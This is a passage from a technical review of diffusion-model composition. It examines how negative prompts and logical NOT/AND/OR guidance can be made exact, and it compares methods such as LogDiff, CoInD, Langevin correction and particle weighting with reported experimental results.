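With more than two concepts, the exact formula uses inclusion–exclusion, which subtracts the probability of each concept, adds back the probability of each pair, subtracts that of each triple, and so on. For k concepts it has up to 2ᵏ terms, or 8 for three concepts and 1,048,576 for twenty. The sampler would also need a direction for each combination, so a model with directions for "red" and "car" would need another for "red car". A user could instead forbid one concept that covers the whole list, but every new list would then need its own concept.

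Alesiani and colleagues identify two structures in which any formula has an exact form that satisfies their conditions. In one, concepts fall into categories such as colour and shape. Each output has exactly one value from each category, and the categories are conditionally independent. Probabilities then add up within a category and multiply across categories. For a user who forbids red, green, cars and boats,

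P(none) = (1 − p_red − p_green) · (1 − p_car − p_boat)

The number of terms grows only with the length of the list. The rules also cover combinations, such as forbidding red cars but allowing other cars and other red things. Forbidding one such pair takes a short formula, but an arbitrary set of forbidden combinations may need a very long one. Shapes3D, for example, a dataset of computer-generated images of objects in rooms, has six attributes and 480,000 combinations of their values. The sampler's extra work grows in proportion to the length of the formula, so an exact formula may still require a lot of computation.

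The other structure is a taxonomy, in which any two concepts either exclude each other or are nested, as "car" is inside "vehicle". If a user forbids vehicles, cars and dogs, the software can drop "cars", because the ban on vehicles already covers them. The remaining concepts exclude each other, so P(none) is 1 − p_vehicle − p_dog. The same step reduces "red, scarlet, crimson" to "red" if the taxonomy lists scarlet and crimson as kinds of red.

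Taxonomies have another advantage, which Alesiani and colleagues include in their proof. If no finished picture can be both a cat and a dog, the probability of both is zero at every noise level. Nested concepts also stay nested at every noise level, but independence doesn't carry over. So for exclusive and nested concepts, it is enough to know how they are related in finished outputs.

Many practical lists contain concepts that are neither mutually exclusive nor nested, such as a request for a street scene with no people, cars or writing. These concepts are also unlikely to be independent, since cars have drivers and number plates.

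Even with the right structure, errors in the probabilities can add up. Suppose a list has twenty mutually exclusive concepts, each with a probability of 0.045, so the chance of avoiding them all is 0.10. If the classifier estimates each probability as 0.05, they sum to 1, so the estimated chance of avoiding them all is zero and the push becomes infinite. Alesiani and colleagues acknowledge that the NOT rule amplifies estimation errors, which is the weakness Choi and colleagues criticised in the odds rule. The LogDiff software caps the coefficients at 3, below the 4.5 needed in the cat and dog example.

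### How well the exact rules worked

Alesiani and colleagues tested LogDiff on coloured handwritten digits, Shapes3D and photographs of celebrities. For the pictures, a classifier trained on noisy images supplied the concept probabilities. They compared LogDiff with a constant-weight method that subtracts each forbidden concept's direction once and averages the two directions for "A or B".

Their main measure is the conformity score, the percentage of generated images that satisfy the formula according to a classifier. For each type of task, they used 100 formulas and drew 100 samples per formula.

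| Task | Unguided model | Constant weights | LogDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, one NOT | 90.0 | 99.5 | 96.5 |
| Coloured digits, five operators | 48.9 | 75.2 | 94.4 |
| Shapes3D, one NOT | 87.5 | 98.7 | 96.4 |
| Shapes3D, five operators | 33.2 | 57.9 | 87.6 |

Constant weights do better than the exact coefficient on a single NOT because they steer sampling away from the forbidden digit more strongly. An image that is still mostly noise has about a 10% chance of becoming that digit, so the exact coefficient is 0.11. A constant weight of 1 is nine times larger, and it stays at 1 even after the digit has become very unlikely.

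The stronger push reduces diversity. Alesiani and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the attribute combinations in each batch of 100 images, which is higher when the images are more varied. As they raised the overall guidance strength from 1 to 2.5, diversity fell with constant weights and stayed high with LogDiff. Sample images for "not 1" show the same difference. Entropy is a useful sign of fidelity here because the original digits and colours are spread fairly evenly. If the original distribution were uneven, the most varied samples would not be the most faithful.

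On the celebrity photographs, constant weights had no advantage. For a single NOT, 75% of images generated with constant weights satisfied the formula, compared with 80% for LogDiff. FID, a measure of image quality (lower is better), was 21.60 without guidance, 23.61 with LogDiff and 32.87 with constant weights.

On the coloured digits, 3.5% of LogDiff's images still broke the prohibition, about a third of the unguided rate. The exact target should contain almost no such images, since few finished digits are ambiguous. One likely cause is the cap of 3, which takes effect when the concept probability passes 75%, just when the most correction is needed. The scoring classifier also misreads about 1.6% of digits.

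An extra technique raised LogDiff's conformity scores on NOT to 98.4 for the coloured digits and 99.3 for Shapes3D. It replaces each concept A in a formula with "A but not B", where B is A's most likely rival in the current state. This changes the samples because the software combines "A" and "not B" as if they were independent, even though a picture of a 3 is already not a picture of an 8. The higher conformity therefore came from departing from the exact formula. The added "not B" may compensate for a network that confuses similar classes, and at moderate strength it also improved FID on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

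The large gain on formulas with five operators provides little evidence about lists of prohibitions. Only ANDs and ORs counted as operators, and each part of a formula had a 5% chance of being negated. A formula with five operators has eleven parts, so it contains about half a NOT on average. Most of the constant method's shortfall comes from ORs, where it blends the alternatives. For example, it may produce an orange object when asked for a red or yellow one. None of the reported experiments tests a list of several NOTs.

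One experiment combined a requirement with a prohibition by generating small molecules meant to bind to one protein, GRM5, and avoid another, RRM1. Docking software estimated binding strength, with lower scores meaning stronger binding. The molecules averaged −9.01 for GRM5 and −8.11 for RRM1. When the researchers asked for molecules that bind to both proteins, the averages were −8.99 and −8.11, so changing "and" to "and not" made practically no difference by this measure. With weighted particles, the average for RRM1 was −8.43 under "and" and −7.92 under "and not". But binding to GRM5 also weakened, and the results varied too much between runs to show a clear effect.

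### What models learn about attributes that occur together

LogDiff takes the model's scores for single concepts as given. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, examined whether ordinary training produces scores that can be combined in this way. They used ten digits in ten colours and trained models on three versions of the data:

- In the uniform version, every digit appeared equally often in every colour.
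- In the non-uniform version, each digit had two favourite colours, with about 25% of its images in each, and about 6% in each of the other eight.
- In the partial version, each digit appeared only in its one or two favourite colours, so the model saw 19 of the 100 combinations.

If most of the 4s in the training data are green or pink, the model's score for "4" also pulls the image towards green and pink. Likewise, subtracting the score for "green" pushes the image away from the digits that are usually green. The scores for "4" and "green" therefore don't describe separate attributes, even if the network has learned its training data perfectly.

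To measure the dependence, Gaudi and colleagues used the diffusion model as a classifier. They compared the probability it gave each digit-colour pair with the product of its separate probabilities for the digit and the colour. The gap was 0.16 for uniform data, 0.30 for non-uniform data and 2.75 for partial data. They call the gap a Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the standard version can't exceed 1 bit, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing the three models.

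The effect appears in a task without any prohibition. The non-uniform model produced correct images 99.98% of the time when the researchers asked for a digit and a colour together, but 86.10% of the time when they combined its separate scores for the two. The model could draw the images, so the drop came from combining the scores. With partial data, where the researchers asked only for combinations that the model had never seen, 33.14% of the images were correct when they asked for both together and 7.40% when they combined the scores.

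### "A 4, but not green or pink"

For prohibitions, Gaudi and colleagues use the inverse-probability form of NOT. They treat "4 and not (green or pink)" as "4 and not green" combined with "4 and not pink". The resulting score is

2 · s₄(x) − s_green(x) − s_pink(x) + s(x)

Written as changes to the ordinary score, this is

s(x) + 2 · (s₄(x) − s(x)) − (s_green(x) − s(x)) − (s_pink(x) − s(x))

If digit and colour are conditionally independent, the exact rules give a different result:

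s(x) + (s₄(x) − s(x)) − [p_green · (s_green(x) − s(x)) + p_pink · (s_pink(x) − s(x))] / (1 − p_green − p_pink)

The simpler formula counts the 4 twice because it appears in both halves. It also gives each colour a fixed coefficient of 1. Early in sampling, when each of the ten colours has a probability of about 0.1, the exact coefficient is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The simpler formula also combines the two prohibitions as if green and pink were independent, although a digit has only one colour.

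To reduce the learned dependence, Gaudi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. For two randomly chosen attributes i and j, the penalty is

‖s_ij(x) − s_i(x) − s_j(x) + s(x)‖²

where s_ij is the model's score when asked for both attributes together. The penalty is zero when the joint score equals the combination of the separate scores. They call models trained in this way CoInD models. The next table gives the percentage of correct images from a standard model and from a CoInD model.

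| Training data | Two forbidden colours, standard | Two forbidden colours, CoInD | Two forbidden digits, standard | Two forbidden digits, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.30 | 99.33 | 81.64 | 89.60 |
| Non-uniform | 81.61 | 92.41 | 70.44 | 84.98 |
| Partial | 5.09 | 53.28 | 33.86 | 52.59 |

CoInD and LogDiff both report conformity scores for NOT on coloured digits, but the scores are not comparable. A LogDiff task forbids one digit or one colour, and an unguided model succeeds about 90% of the time. A CoInD task requires one digit and forbids two colours, or requires one colour and forbids two digits. Random choice from all combinations would succeed about 8% of the time, and an image can fail by showing the wrong digit even if it avoids the forbidden colours. CoInD's scores for partial data also cover only combinations missing from the training set.

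In the CoInD experiments, uneven training data made prohibitions less reliable. The penalty restored some of that reliability, but nearly half of the images from the model trained on partial data were still wrong.

### Errors that remain after the fix

A test on Shapes3D helps separate the effect of learned dependence from that of the formula for NOT. Gaudi and colleagues specified five attributes of a picture directly and the object's shape by forbidding three of the four possible shapes, so only one combination of attributes was correct. With uniform training data, the standard model produced it 48.43% of the time and the CoInD model 55.46%. When they named the shape directly, the CoInD model succeeded 95.31% of the time.

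The two descriptions mean the same thing, and under the exact rules they would get the same score, because the probability of the fourth shape is 1 minus the total probability of the three forbidden ones. The gap of 40 percentage points therefore can't come simply from the model's inability to draw the picture. It probably comes from the inverse-probability formula, which treats the three mutually exclusive shapes as independent and pushes away from each with a fixed strength.

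The training penalty also has a theoretical gap because it compares attributes in pairs, and pairwise independence doesn't ensure that three or more prohibitions combine exactly. For example, two fair coin tosses can produce three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two results differ. Any two of these events are independent, so multiplying the separate chances gives a probability of 1/8 that none of the three occurs. The true probability is 1/4, because none occurs whenever both coins land tails. Gaudi and colleagues justify the pairwise calculation, which takes less compute, by citing a mathematical result that pairwise and full independence are nearly equivalent when there are many attributes. That result doesn't guarantee exactness for a particular short list.

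Making the attributes independent can also change the original distribution, but on the non-uniform data the change seems to have been an improvement. The colours of a digit in the training data have an entropy of about 3.0 bits. When the researchers asked for the digit 4, the entropy of the colours was 1.71 bits with the standard model and 2.63 bits with CoInD, so the standard model had exaggerated the pattern in its data and CoInD was closer to the training data. If the penalty is too strong, though, the model starts to ignore the requested attributes altogether.

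In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested the penalty on photographs of celebrities, without any prohibitions. They trained a model on every combination of gender and blond or non-blond hair except blond women. The measured dependence was 1.68, compared with 0.37 for a model that had seen all four combinations, and 41.33% of images were correct instead of 96.58%. The penalty reduced the dependence to 0.36 and raised the share of correct images to 85.43%. The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise blond hair from the generated images. With the penalty, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 55.8% to 80.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%. The researchers attribute the fall to a trade-off between reproducing the training data and enforcing independence.

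The earlier CoInD paper tests a prohibition with a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on celebrity photographs that included no smiling men. The researchers asked for a smiling celebrity and subtracted the prompt for a female celebrity. The images showed a smiling man 11.02% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 18.80% with the penalty. As with the shapes, naming the wanted result worked far better than excluding its alternative. A single prompt for a smiling male celebrity succeeded 58.57% of the time with the same penalised model.

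### Lengthening the list

Blohm and Garg (2026), in *Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models*, identify another flaw in dividing by each forbidden distribution in turn. Excluding p₂ and p₃ from p₁ in this way gives

p₁ / (p₂ · p₃)

If dividing means NOT and multiplying means AND, this is also the formula for "not both", but the user wants "neither". They suggest that p₁ / (p₂ + p₃) is closer to that meaning.

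Two outputs with the same density under p₁, A and B, show how dividing by the product of the concept densities differs from dividing by their sum. A is typical of the first forbidden concept and very untypical of the second, with densities of 1 and 0.001. B is fairly untypical of both, with a density of 0.1 under each. Dividing by the product multiplies A's weight by 1,000 and B's by 100, so it favours A, which clearly contains a forbidden concept. Dividing by the sum multiplies A's weight by about 1 and B's by 5, so it favours B.

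Blohm and Garg propose a different set of operations, based on fuzzy logic, a form of logic in which statements can be partly true. Their version of AND is

(p₁^(−λ) + p₂^(−λ))^(−1/λ)

Here λ is an adjustable setting, not a guidance scale. The result never exceeds the smaller of the two densities, so if one part is a valid distribution, the combination has a finite total even if the other part does not. Listing a concept twice also has a limited effect, lowering the weight of any output by at most 7% before rescaling when λ = 10. But a large λ can make the sampler switch abruptly between the scores it is combining.

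None of these papers tests a growing list of pure prohibitions against a known target distribution. The closest experiment is a small logical puzzle by Blohm and Garg, who combined 2 or 10 models and knew which clusters of outputs each formula allowed. They drew about 16,000 samples and measured what share landed in allowed clusters and how evenly those samples covered those clusters.

One formula, called "one-hot", contains many negated terms. With two models, 97% of its samples landed in allowed clusters, but with ten models only 7% did. The samples in allowed clusters were spread perfectly evenly in both cases. The usual products and mixtures of distributions put no samples in allowed clusters with either two or ten models. Because the formula mixes AND, OR and NOT, the fall from 97% to 7% can't be attributed to the number of prohibitions alone.

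An "exclusive or" formula for ten models combines more than 1,000 score terms, yet 89% of its samples landed in allowed clusters, compared with 97% for two models, so the formula's length wasn't the only difficulty.

A special case suggests how the allowed outputs can stay in proportion while many forbidden ones remain. If λ is 1 and the original model is both the reference for Blohm and Garg's NOT and one of the terms joined by AND, the formula reduces to the symmetric contrast of Garipov and colleagues. This contrast is a soft prohibition, so forbidden outputs can still dominate the samples if they greatly outnumber the allowed ones.

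## Does the sampler reach the composed distribution?

A diffusion model moves through a sequence of distributions, from pure noise to clean images, and needs a score at every noise level. A formula such as p(x) / p(c|x)^λ defines only the last distribution in that sequence. Software usually fills in the others by applying the same formula to the noisy versions of the models. The result can be wrong even if the network is perfect and the steps are very small.

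### Noise first or composition first

Du and colleagues traced the problem to the order in which noise is added and distributions are combined. The sampler reverses a noising process, so it needs the score of the composed distribution after noise is added. Adding up the scores of the noisy models gives a different score, because the noise is added before the distributions are combined. The two scores are the same when there is no noise, but usually differ otherwise.

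The one-dimensional example used for negative guidance shows the gap between the composed distribution and the one an ordinary sampler follows. The original model is N(0, 1), the forbidden concept follows N(1, 0.25), and the guidance scale is 0.1. For one copy of the prohibition, the formula gives N(−0.57, 1.43). Adding noise of variance 1 to this gives N(−0.57, 2.43). Adding the noise to both models before applying the formula gives N(−0.17, 2.13). An ordinary sampler uses the score of N(−0.17, 2.13), so at this noise level it shifts the mean away from the concept by only 0.17 instead of 0.57.

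For normal distributions, we can calculate the distribution of the ordinary sampler's outputs if it starts from pure noise and takes infinitely small steps. With k copies of the prohibition, the samples have mean −(4^(0.1k) − 1) / 0.75 and variance (4^(0.2k) − 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.15k).

| Copies | Formula, mean and variance | Ordinary sampler, mean and variance | Sampler's outputs flagged by a detector |
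|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 and 1.43 | −0.20 and 1.19 | 8.4% |
| 2 | −2 and 2.5 | −0.43 and 1.42 | 7.0% |
| 3 | −12 and 10 | −0.69 and 1.71 | 5.8% |
| 4 | no distribution | −0.99 and 2.06 | 4.7% |

The sampler never reaches the distribution defined by the formula. In this example, its error keeps it much closer than the formula to the exact target, which has a mean of −0.11 and a variance of 0.96. This may be one reason why long negative prompts fail less badly in practice than the formula suggests. But the sampler still drifts further from the target with every copy. With four copies, the formula defines no distribution, yet the sampler still produces ordinary-looking samples, so a user would see no sign of a problem.

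Rules that use the concept probability at every noise level, such as LogDiff's, avoid the mismatch. Suppose the original model produces a finished output and noise turns it into the state x. The density of noisy states that came from allowed outputs is

p(x) · P(allowed | x)

where p is the density of the noisy model. Dividing by Z, the total probability of allowed outputs, gives exactly the target distribution with noise added. The order of operations causes no trouble here because the probability already refers to the finished output.

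For one concept with prior π, the exact target density is p(x) − π · p(x|c), before rescaling. Adding noise to a difference of two densities gives the same result as adding noise to each and then subtracting, which isn't true of a ratio. In the one-dimensional example, the mean of the exact target is therefore −0.11 at every noise level. A sampler with the exact score needs small enough steps but no further correction. However, that score is hard to calculate when several forbidden concepts depend on each other.

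### Letting each noise level settle

Du and colleagues kept the summed scores and changed the sampler. At each noise level, the summed scores belong to a definite distribution, but not the one that the reverse process requires. The distributions for successive levels also lead smoothly from a simple normal distribution to the desired product. The corrected sampler therefore takes several small, noisy Langevin steps along the score at each level before moving to the next. With enough small steps, the samples settle into the composed distribution for that level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a distribution through many small random moves.

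One test on products of two-dimensional distributions measured the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product, where higher is better. The ordinary sampler scored −6.47, or −2.92 when given as many steps as the corrected samplers. Adding Langevin steps raised the score to 1.79, so the improvement came from letting the samples settle at each noise level, not simply from extra computation.

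A Langevin step of finite size adds a small error. A Metropolis test removes this error by comparing the probability of the sample before and after each move and sometimes rejecting the move. The test requires an energy, since a score alone doesn't give the ratio of two probabilities. Du and colleagues trained models that output an energy and sampled from them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample momentum so that it travels further between tests.

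They also combined up to five conditions on images of simple shapes. Each condition required an object in a particular place, and an image counted as correct only if it met every condition.

| Objects requested | Ordinary sampler | Langevin steps | Energy model with Metropolis test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 71.8% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 72.7% |

Every method got worse as the number of objects grew, though the most accurate sampler did better with five objects than the ordinary one did with one. The conditions all required objects to be present, so this test did not cover prohibitions. Du and colleagues also applied negation, for example to request a horse outdoors on a day that was not sunny, but they judged those results from sample images.

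The correction can make sampling five times slower, and using an energy model doubles the memory and computation on top of that. Each Langevin step also moves a sample only a short distance. If the allowed outputs form separate clusters, a sample may stay in the cluster where it started, and the clusters can keep the wrong proportions even when each one looks right. *Product of Experts for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Murtuza-Lanier and colleagues, 2025) warns that a chain of local moves can take exponentially long to find likely scenes. This poor mixing makes the samples less faithful to the composed distribution, but a detector for forbidden content won't catch it because the outputs are all allowed.

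### Weighting samples by their history

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct the mismatch with weighted particles. They run many samples, or particles, in parallel using the composed score, and weight each one to account for the difference between the distribution the sampler produces and the composed distribution. They occasionally resample the particles with probability proportional to weight, which tends to copy heavy particles and drop light ones.

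For negative guidance with one concept, the logarithm of a particle's weight grows at the rate

(σ²/2) · λ(1 + λ) · ‖s_c(x) − s(x)‖²

where σ sets how much noise the sampler adds per unit of time. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weights cost almost nothing extra. With infinitely many particles and exact scores, the weighted particles follow the composed distribution at every noise level.

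A particle gains the most weight where the concept model and the ordinary model differ most, which Koulischer and colleagues found is far from the forbidden concept. In the one-dimensional example with one copy, the weights therefore move the sample mean from the ordinary sampler's −0.20 to the formula's −0.57, which is further from the exact target. With four copies, the composed distribution stops existing once the noise variance falls to 0.05, so the weights no longer have a valid target. A better sampler matches the composed distribution more closely, but for negative guidance that distribution is often the wrong one. Particles can also follow the exact target if their weights come from an exact formula, as in Takagi and Sugiyama's method.

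Extending the calculation to k concepts shows what a longer list does to the weights. Let dᵢ be the direction s_cᵢ(x) − s(x) for concept i. The growth rate is then

(σ²/2) · [λ · (‖d₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖dₖ‖²) + λ² · ‖d₁ + ⋯ + dₖ‖²]

Suppose λ is 1 and a user forbids ten concepts whose directions all have length 1. The bracket equals 20 if the directions are perpendicular and 110 if the concepts are synonyms with the same direction. Synonyms therefore tend to make the weights much more uneven, as well as distorting the formula.

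Uneven weights waste particles. The usual measure of this waste is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If one of 100 particles holds half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4. Resampling then fills the batch with copies of a few particles, and the estimated proportions among allowed outputs become unreliable.

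Zhang and colleagues combine the two corrections. They run several particles, give each one Langevin steps at every noise level, and resample using scores from models that rate how well an image fits the instructions. When they inserted objects into photographs, ratings of how well the images matched the text rose from 0.44 with an earlier editing method to 0.82. The experts in the product describe wanted content, such as an object in a given pose. The last step of their outlined algorithm returns the particle with the highest score instead of drawing one according to its weight. This suits a user who wants one good picture, but the outputs no longer follow the product distribution.

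### The sum of the exponents

Both corrections assume that there is a composed distribution at every noise level. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Collapse of Generative Paths*, give a test for this. Suppose we multiply several models together, each raised to a power βᵢ, with negative powers for division. Pixel values are bounded, so a noisy image that lies very far from all real images must owe its position to noise. There, every noisy model falls off roughly like exp(−‖x‖²/2α²), where α is the amount of noise. The composition therefore falls off like exp(−B‖x‖²/2α²), where

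B = β₁ + β₂ + ⋯

If B is positive, the total is finite and the noisy distribution exists. If B is negative, the formula grows without limit and the distribution doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues prove this for data in a bounded range, provided the formula also works for finished outputs. If B is exactly zero, the general theorem doesn't determine whether the distribution exists.

The test separates two ways of writing "none of these". Plain division by k concepts gives

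p(x) / (p(x|c₁)^λ ⋯ p(x|cₖ)^λ), with B = 1 − kλ

Guidance-style subtraction removes only the difference between each concept's score and the ordinary score. This raises p to the power 1 + kλ and each concept's distribution to the power −λ, so the exponents add up to 1 for any number of concepts k.

| Concepts, with λ = 0.1 | B, plain division | Variance of the starting noise, plain division | B, guidance-style subtraction |
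|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 11 | −0.1 | none | 1 |

With plain division, the exponents sum to zero when k = 1/λ, and the formula then doesn't define a probability distribution. The original model's outputs include the forbidden ones, so p(x) is at least the concept's prior times p(x|cᵢ), for every concept and at every noise level. When kλ = 1, the ratio in the formula therefore never falls below a fixed positive number, and its total over all possible states is infinite. Du and colleagues used a power of 0.5 for negation, which allows only one plain division.

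The distribution also becomes less useful well before B reaches zero. Lee and colleagues show that, at a given noise level, most samples fall within a radius roughly proportional to 1/√B, so samples spread further as the list approaches its limit.

Guidance-style subtraction passes the test for any number of concepts, but the formula can still be wrong. The one-dimensional example has B = 1 and still fails with four copies, because normal distributions are unbounded and the theorem doesn't cover them. If we cut off the example at a fixed distance, the formula would define a valid distribution again, but most of its samples would be close to the cut-off.

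When models use different noise schedules, the validity of the combined distribution depends on the sum of βᵢ/αᵢ², which can turn negative partway through sampling even if the first and last distributions are valid. One example from Lee and colleagues multiplies two normal distributions and divides by two others. The result is valid for pure noise and for finished outputs, but halfway between them it grows without limit. This problem doesn't affect negative prompts for a single model, because they share one schedule, but it could affect a prohibition taken from a separately trained model.

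The repair, called Adaptive Path Correction with Exponents (ACE), raises a positive exponent at the intermediate noise levels, returns it to its original value at the end, and adjusts the particle weights to match. It cut the error by three quarters on a synthetic pattern and raised the share of correct attributes by 9.6 percentage points on an image task. Since ACE leaves the final exponents unchanged, it can't fix a formula for a list of prohibitions that is invalid for finished outputs.

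### Keeping the weights under control

The sum B also affects the particle weights. Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, start from the fact that many different samplers can reach the same composed distribution, each with its own weights. They study a family with one main setting, written η here, which controls how strongly the sampler follows the composed score s* = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + ⋯. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a particle's weight grows at the rate

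(σ²/2) · [(η − 1/B) · ‖s*‖² − (1/B) · Σ βⱼβₖ‖sⱼ − sₖ‖² + (η − 1) · Σ βₖ ∇·sₖ]

The middle sum runs over all pairs of models. In the last term, ∇·s is the divergence of a score, which measures how quickly the score field spreads out around x. Kim and colleagues expect the divergence to stay bounded for most data as long as some noise remains.

The squared score in the first term is the main danger, because it can grow without limit far from the data. Choosing η = 1/B cancels it. Skreta and colleagues use η = 1, which is the same choice when B = 1. Guidance-style subtraction has B = 1 for any number of concepts, so η = 1 already cancels the squared score there. In plain division with λ = 0.1, 1/B rises from 1.1 with one concept to 10 with nine, and the disagreement between the models then counts ten times as much.

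The effect of this disagreement depends on the signs of the exponents. When all the exponents are positive, the middle term can only lower a particle's weight, which limits how fast any particle can come to dominate. A list of prohibitions has one positive exponent, for the original model, and a negative one for each concept, so disagreement between the original and a concept raises the weight. For this case, Kim and colleagues prove a lower limit on the growth rate instead, which doesn't prevent a few particles from dominating.

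Bounded data give a better guarantee. The difference between two models' scores is proportional to the difference between the clean images they predict, and that difference is bounded if every pixel stays within a fixed range. The growth rate at η = 1/B is then bounded above and below, for exponents of either sign, as long as B is positive. But these bounds can move arbitrarily far apart as the noise disappears, which is also when the sampler fixes the details of the output.

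Limiting the growth rate doesn't guarantee the most accurate samples. In the experiments, settings near 1/B often did best for raising a single model to a power, but a value between 1/B and 1 often worked better for multiplying three mixtures of normal distributions. The experiments used only positive exponents, so only theory supports the results for prohibitions.

The family has a second setting, which adds Langevin motion without changing the formula for the weights. Kim and colleagues prove that as this motion becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal and the unweighted samples follow the composed distribution. Markov chain steps and particle weights can therefore partly replace each other. Stronger motion requires smaller time steps, so the sampler needs more steps in exchange for fewer particles. Stronger motion helped in most of the experiments, with two exceptions that the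 researchers couldn't explain.

### When summed scores are enough

In some cases the ordinary sampler is exact without correction. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) studied how to combine wanted objects. In one example, one model places an object in the lower left of a picture and another places one in the upper right. Neither model ever produces a picture with both objects, so the product of the two distributions is zero everywhere, even though the user wants a picture with both.

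Bradley and colleagues define the goal as a projective composition, in which the combined distribution matches each component on the feature that component is responsible for. Here, the lower left should look as it does in the first model's pictures, and the upper right as it does in the second's.

The paper then gives a condition, called factorised conditionals, under which summed scores achieve this goal. The pixels must divide into separate regions, one for each model and one for the remaining background. Each model must have its own distribution over its region, independent of the other pixels, which must follow a background distribution shared by all the models. The sampler starts from the background's score and adds each model's difference from it. By Theorem 5.3 in the paper, the ordinary reverse process then produces the correct composition. Noise affects each pixel separately, so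 each model's contribution stays inside its own region at every noise level, and composing before adding noise gives the same result as composing after.

The researchers tested this with up to nine objects, using images based on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes:

- With single-object models and an empty scene as the background, the method placed several objects correctly but got worse as the number approached nine. Shadows and overlaps make the regions slightly dependent.
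- With the same single-object models and a background model that put one object in a random place, the method failed, and requests for many objects often produced none.
- With models trained on crowded scenes of one to five objects, the method could produce more than five, though with visible flaws at high numbers.

The second result probably arose because every training picture contained exactly one object. A request for an object at one location therefore also acted as a prohibition on objects everywhere else. With nine requests, each requested location received one push towards an object and eight pushes away from it.

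None of these tests includes an explicit prohibition. If each forbidden object could appear only in its own part of the picture, independently of the others, the exact adjustments for the prohibitions would also stay in separate regions. But "no people" and "no writing" usually apply to the whole picture.

The regions can also be abstract features, such as style and subject, as long as a smooth, reversible transformation separates them. Bradley and colleagues prove that the composed distribution is still correct in this case, but they have no general guarantee that a sampler can reach it. Yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones, although all of these pairs have a correct composition in theory. Samplers that add Langevin corrections also failed on the difficult pairs.

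One possible cause is that a composition can change abruptly while its parts change smoothly. Bradley and colleagues prove that, for any speed limit, some distributions change gradually with the noise level while their composition moves faster than the limit. The one-dimensional example shows how a repeated prohibition can cause this. With three copies of the prohibition and noise of variance 0.05, the composed distribution has a mean of −4.2. Removing the remaining noise hardly changes the original model or the concept, but the composed mean jumps to −12. A Markov chain would have to move its samples this far at the very end, and particles would have to start near the right place by chance.

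### Starting from something other than noise

Some models transform one kind of example into another instead of starting from noise. *Logical Guidance of Stochastic Interpolants* (Gerhartz, Alesiani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn letters into coloured digits, or one molecule into another. A stochastic interpolant is a general method for building a path between two distributions. The model learns a score and a velocity, which is the average direction and speed of samples passing through a point x.

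The rules for combining scores remain exact on any such path, under the same conditions as before. For velocities, the rule for NOT is exact as well. The ordinary velocity v is an average over finished outputs with and without the concept:

v = p · v_c + (1 − p) · v_not c

where p is the concept probability. Solving for the last velocity gives

v_not c = v − [p / (1 − p)] · (v_c − v)

This is the odds rule from Dynamic Negative Guidance, with velocities in place of scores. The rule for "A or B" is also exact when A and B exclude each other, so banning both cats and dogs from pictures of a single animal adds no error.

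The rule for AND can fail even when the two conditions are conditionally independent. Gerhartz and colleagues prove that if the conditions have probabilities a and b, the combined velocity differs from the correct one by

−(1 − a)(1 − b) · Δ

Here Δ measures whether the two conditions interact in their effect on the movement. To combine two prohibitions, we set a = 1 − p₁ and b = 1 − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the forbidden concepts. The error becomes

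−p₁p₂ · Δ, with Δ = v_neither − v_only 1 − v_only 2 + v_both

Each velocity in Δ is the average for finished outputs of that type. If both concepts have a probability of 5%, the factor in front of Δ is 0.0025. At 60% each it is 0.36, so the error can be large in states that are likely to end up forbidden. A longer list adds more of these errors. When a twentieth independent concept is added to nineteen others, all at 5%, the factor for that step is about 0.03, because there is a 62% chance that at least one of the nineteen will appear.

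In an example from Gerhartz and colleagues, the finished outputs lie close to 0, 1, 2 or 10 with equal probability, and a sample has reached position 5 halfway along its path. One prohibition rules out 2 and 10, and the other rules out 1 and 10. Only 0 satisfies both, so the correct velocity is −10. The velocities under each prohibition alone are −9 and −8, and the ordinary velocity is −3.5. The AND rule adds the two separate velocities and subtracts the ordinary one, which gives −13.5, an error of −3.5. The formula predicts this error exactly, with p₁ and p₂ both 0.5 and Δ equal to 14.

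On paths that start from Gaussian noise, Δ is always zero when the conditions are conditionally independent. Velocity and score are linked on these paths by an equation with the same coefficients for every condition, so the exact rules for scores also hold for velocities. The problem therefore doesn't affect ordinary diffusion models.

For other paths, the researchers' method, LoGSI, uses the combined velocity only as a rough guide. It moves each sample a step along this velocity and then corrects it with several Langevin steps that use the exact combined score. Compared with samplers given the same amount of computation, LoGSI raised the share of images that satisfied the formula by up to 14 percentage points for digits and 18 for faces. FID also improved on both tasks. Its reference images all satisfied the same formula, so FID is a better measure of fidelity here than the success rate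 alone.

Both parts of the method matter. For "this digit and this colour", LoGSI succeeded 90.4% of the time with five correction steps. The rate fell to 15.0% when the ordinary velocity replaced the combined one, and to 3.4% with no movement along a velocity. The fixed test formulas contained at most one prohibition, as in "a hat and no glasses". On molecules, extra correction steps made the valid results more likely to satisfy the formula but also produced more chemically invalid ones. Gerhartz and colleagues attribute the invalid molecules to too few correction steps, since the exact distribution would contain only valid ones.

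## Can exact sampling stay affordable as the list of prohibitions grows?

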